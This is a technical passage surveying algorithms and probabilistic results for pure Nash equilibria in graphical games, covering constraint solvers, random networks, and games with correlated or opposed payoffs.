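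For graphical games, Conga 2 limits each constraint to a player and her neighbours. This let it solve a threshold game on a circle of 2,000 players in eight minutes. Circles have treewidth 2, however, so these games were already easy in theory. Complete bipartite graphs are a better test because their treewidth is the size of the smaller side, but the payoffs in the bipartite games are very regular.

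The paper's count of zero equilibria for the public goods game on a tree of 21 players looks wrong. The other counts for this game match those for the best-shot game, such as 4,610 equilibria on a circle of 30 players. Best-shot games on undirected networks always have an equilibrium, and on a 21-player tree with four branches at each of two levels, there are 16.

### Adding conditions only when a candidate fails

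Palmieri and Lallouet's pruning is incorrect for games that forbid some joint strategies, because the action that guarantees a payoff may be unavailable. *Computing Equilibria in Integer Programming Games with Shared Constraints* (Hao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) handles such games with integer programming. The solver first looks for the joint strategy with the lowest total cost, without imposing any equilibrium conditions. Whenever it finds a candidate, it computes each player's best response. If a player could do better, the solver adds a condition that excludes the candidate and continues the search.

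Suppose player 1 chooses a whole number x from 0 to 5, player 2 chooses a whole number y from 1 to 4, and x + y may not exceed 6. Player 1 wants to minimize (6 − x)y. If a candidate equilibrium fails because player 1 would rather choose 4, the solver adds the condition that (6 − x)y is at most 2y whenever y is 1 or 2. The condition doesn't apply when y is 3 or 4, because player 1 can't choose 4 then.

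Hao and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 bin packing, network formation and knapsack games. It found an equilibrium with the best total on all but 43 and proved that 16 have no equilibrium. Most runs finished within minutes, although deciding existence is Σ₂P-complete for integer programming games even without shared constraints. In one of the knapsack benchmarks, the best joint strategy is always an equilibrium, so the benchmark tests how fast a solver can check the equilibrium conditions but not how well it chooses among equilibria.

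Boolean satisfiability solvers can also be used to decide whether a game has a pure equilibrium. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) translates graphical games into Boolean formulas in which each satisfying assignment encodes a pure equilibrium. If the numbers of neighbours and actions per player have fixed limits, building the formula takes time linear in the number of players. Players who want to keep their payoffs private can search for an equilibrium together using the distributed constraint methods that Wahbi and Brown discuss.

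### The expected number of equilibria

Random games show what to expect from payoffs with no pattern at all. Suppose player i has mᵢ actions, and every payoff is an independent draw from a continuous distribution, so that ties have probability 0. The expected number of pure equilibria is then exactly 1:

1. Fix a joint strategy. Player i's action is a best response if its payoff is the highest of mᵢ independent draws, which has probability 1/mᵢ.
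2. Different players' payoffs are independent, so the joint strategy is an equilibrium with probability 1/(m₁ × … × mₙ).
3. There are m₁ × … × mₙ joint strategies, and expectations add even when events are dependent. The total is 1.

The same argument works for a graphical game on any graph, because step 1 compares only payoffs in one player's own table.

The probability that an equilibrium exists can vary even when the average number of equilibria is 1. With two players and two actions each, a random game has no equilibrium with probability 1/8, one with probability 3/4 and two with probability 1/8. If every player's payoff depends on every other player's action, the distribution of the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1 as the number of players grows. The probability of at least one equilibrium therefore approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%.

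### Random networks

Daskalakis and colleagues studied how this probability depends on the network. In their model, there are n players, and each pair is connected with probability p, so a player has about pn neighbours on average. Each player has two actions, and the payoffs are random as above. The table shows how the probability changes as n grows.

| Average number of neighbours | Probability that a pure equilibrium exists |
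|---|---|
| c/n, for a constant c | at least e^(−c/16) in the limit |
| well above 1/n, but below about 0.5 ln n | tends to 0 |
| between about 0.5 ln n and 2 ln n | open |
| at least (2 + ε) ln n, for a constant ε > 0 | tends to 1 − 1/e |

In the first row, the published theorem gives the weaker bound e^(−c/2), but its proof gives e^(−c/16). For 1,000 players, 0.5 ln n is about 3.5 and 2 ln n is about 13.8.

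A pure equilibrium therefore becomes less likely and then more likely as connections increase. With no connections, each player takes her better action, so a pure equilibrium always exists. A few connections create pairs of players linked only to each other, and each such pair plays matching pennies with probability 1/8. One pair playing matching pennies rules out a pure equilibrium for the whole game. With 1,000 players and an average of one neighbour, there are about 68 such pairs, and eight or nine of them play matching pennies. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 5,000.

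The expected number of equilibria is still 1, because the few games with an equilibrium have many. For example, a network of 50 separate pairs has an equilibrium with probability (7/8)⁵⁰, about 0.1%, but when it has any, it has about 800 on average.

Isolated pairs disappear in dense networks. Any two joint strategies usually differ in the actions of at least one neighbour of every player, so whether one is an equilibrium is nearly independent of whether the other is. Since there are many joint strategies and an average of one equilibrium, the number of equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution. Daskalakis and colleagues ask whether small unstable pairs are the last obstacle to disappear as connections increase. If they are, that would help close the gap in the table.

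### Paths, stars and grids

Unstable pairs also occur in connected networks, where two neighbours may play matching pennies whatever everyone else does, which rules out a pure equilibrium. If each player has at most d neighbours, a given pair of neighbours does this with probability at least (1/8) raised to the power 2^(2d−2). As the network grows with d fixed, the probability that it contains such a pair approaches 1. An algorithm can find the pair quickly by checking the payoff tables of adjacent players, although deciding that a game has no pure equilibrium is coNP-complete in general.

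The required network size depends heavily on d. The bound is 1 in 4,096 for a pair on a path, where d is 2. On a grid, where d is 4, it is about 1 in 10⁵⁸, so the theorem gives no useful prediction for grids of any realistic size.

In *The Impact of Network Topology on Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, Dilkina, Gomes and Sabharwal (2007) measured smaller networks directly. With 50 players and two actions each, about 4% of random games on a path had an equilibrium, compared with 25% on a tree with branching factor 5. On a large star, the proportion is 75%. The outer players have one set of best responses to each of the central player's two actions, and her action is a best response to that set with probability ½, so the chance that neither action is a best response is ¼.

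Replacing the centre with m players gives 2ᵐ combinations to try, each stable with probability 1/2ᵐ. For a large enough outer group, the probability of an equilibrium approaches

1 − (1 − 1/2ᵐ)^(2ᵐ),

which falls from 75% towards 63% as m grows. Dilkina and colleagues also found that randomly rewiring a few links in a regular network greatly raised the chance of an equilibrium. Ismaili, Bampis and colleagues, in *How the Number of Strategies Impacts the Likelihood of Equilibria*, extend this line of work to more than two actions per player.

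### When payoffs are related

These probabilities depend on payoffs being independent and never tied. If each player has two actions and every payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a player's current action is a best response with probability ¾ instead of ½. The expected number of equilibria is then 2ⁿ × (¾)ⁿ = 1.5ⁿ, or about 3,300 for 20 players. *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* (2025) cites a result that simple learning rules find a pure equilibrium with high probability in some cases when there are many players, each has two actions, and ties are possible.

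Shared or opposed interests matter as much. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) reviews work on both. For two players with ten actions each and continuous payoffs, the expected numbers are easy to calculate:

| Payoffs | Condition for a joint strategy to be an equilibrium | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | each player's payoff is the highest of her ten | 1 |
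| Always equal | the shared payoff is the highest of 19 in its row and column | 100/19, about 5.3 |
| Always opposite | player 1's payoff is the highest in its column and lowest in its row | about 0.0001 |

Here player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column.

The payoffs in the games used for the solver experiments are also far from independent. The dispersion game with eight players and eight actions has 40,320 pure equilibria, one for each way of giving every player a different action, while a game of the same size with independent continuous payoffs has one on average.
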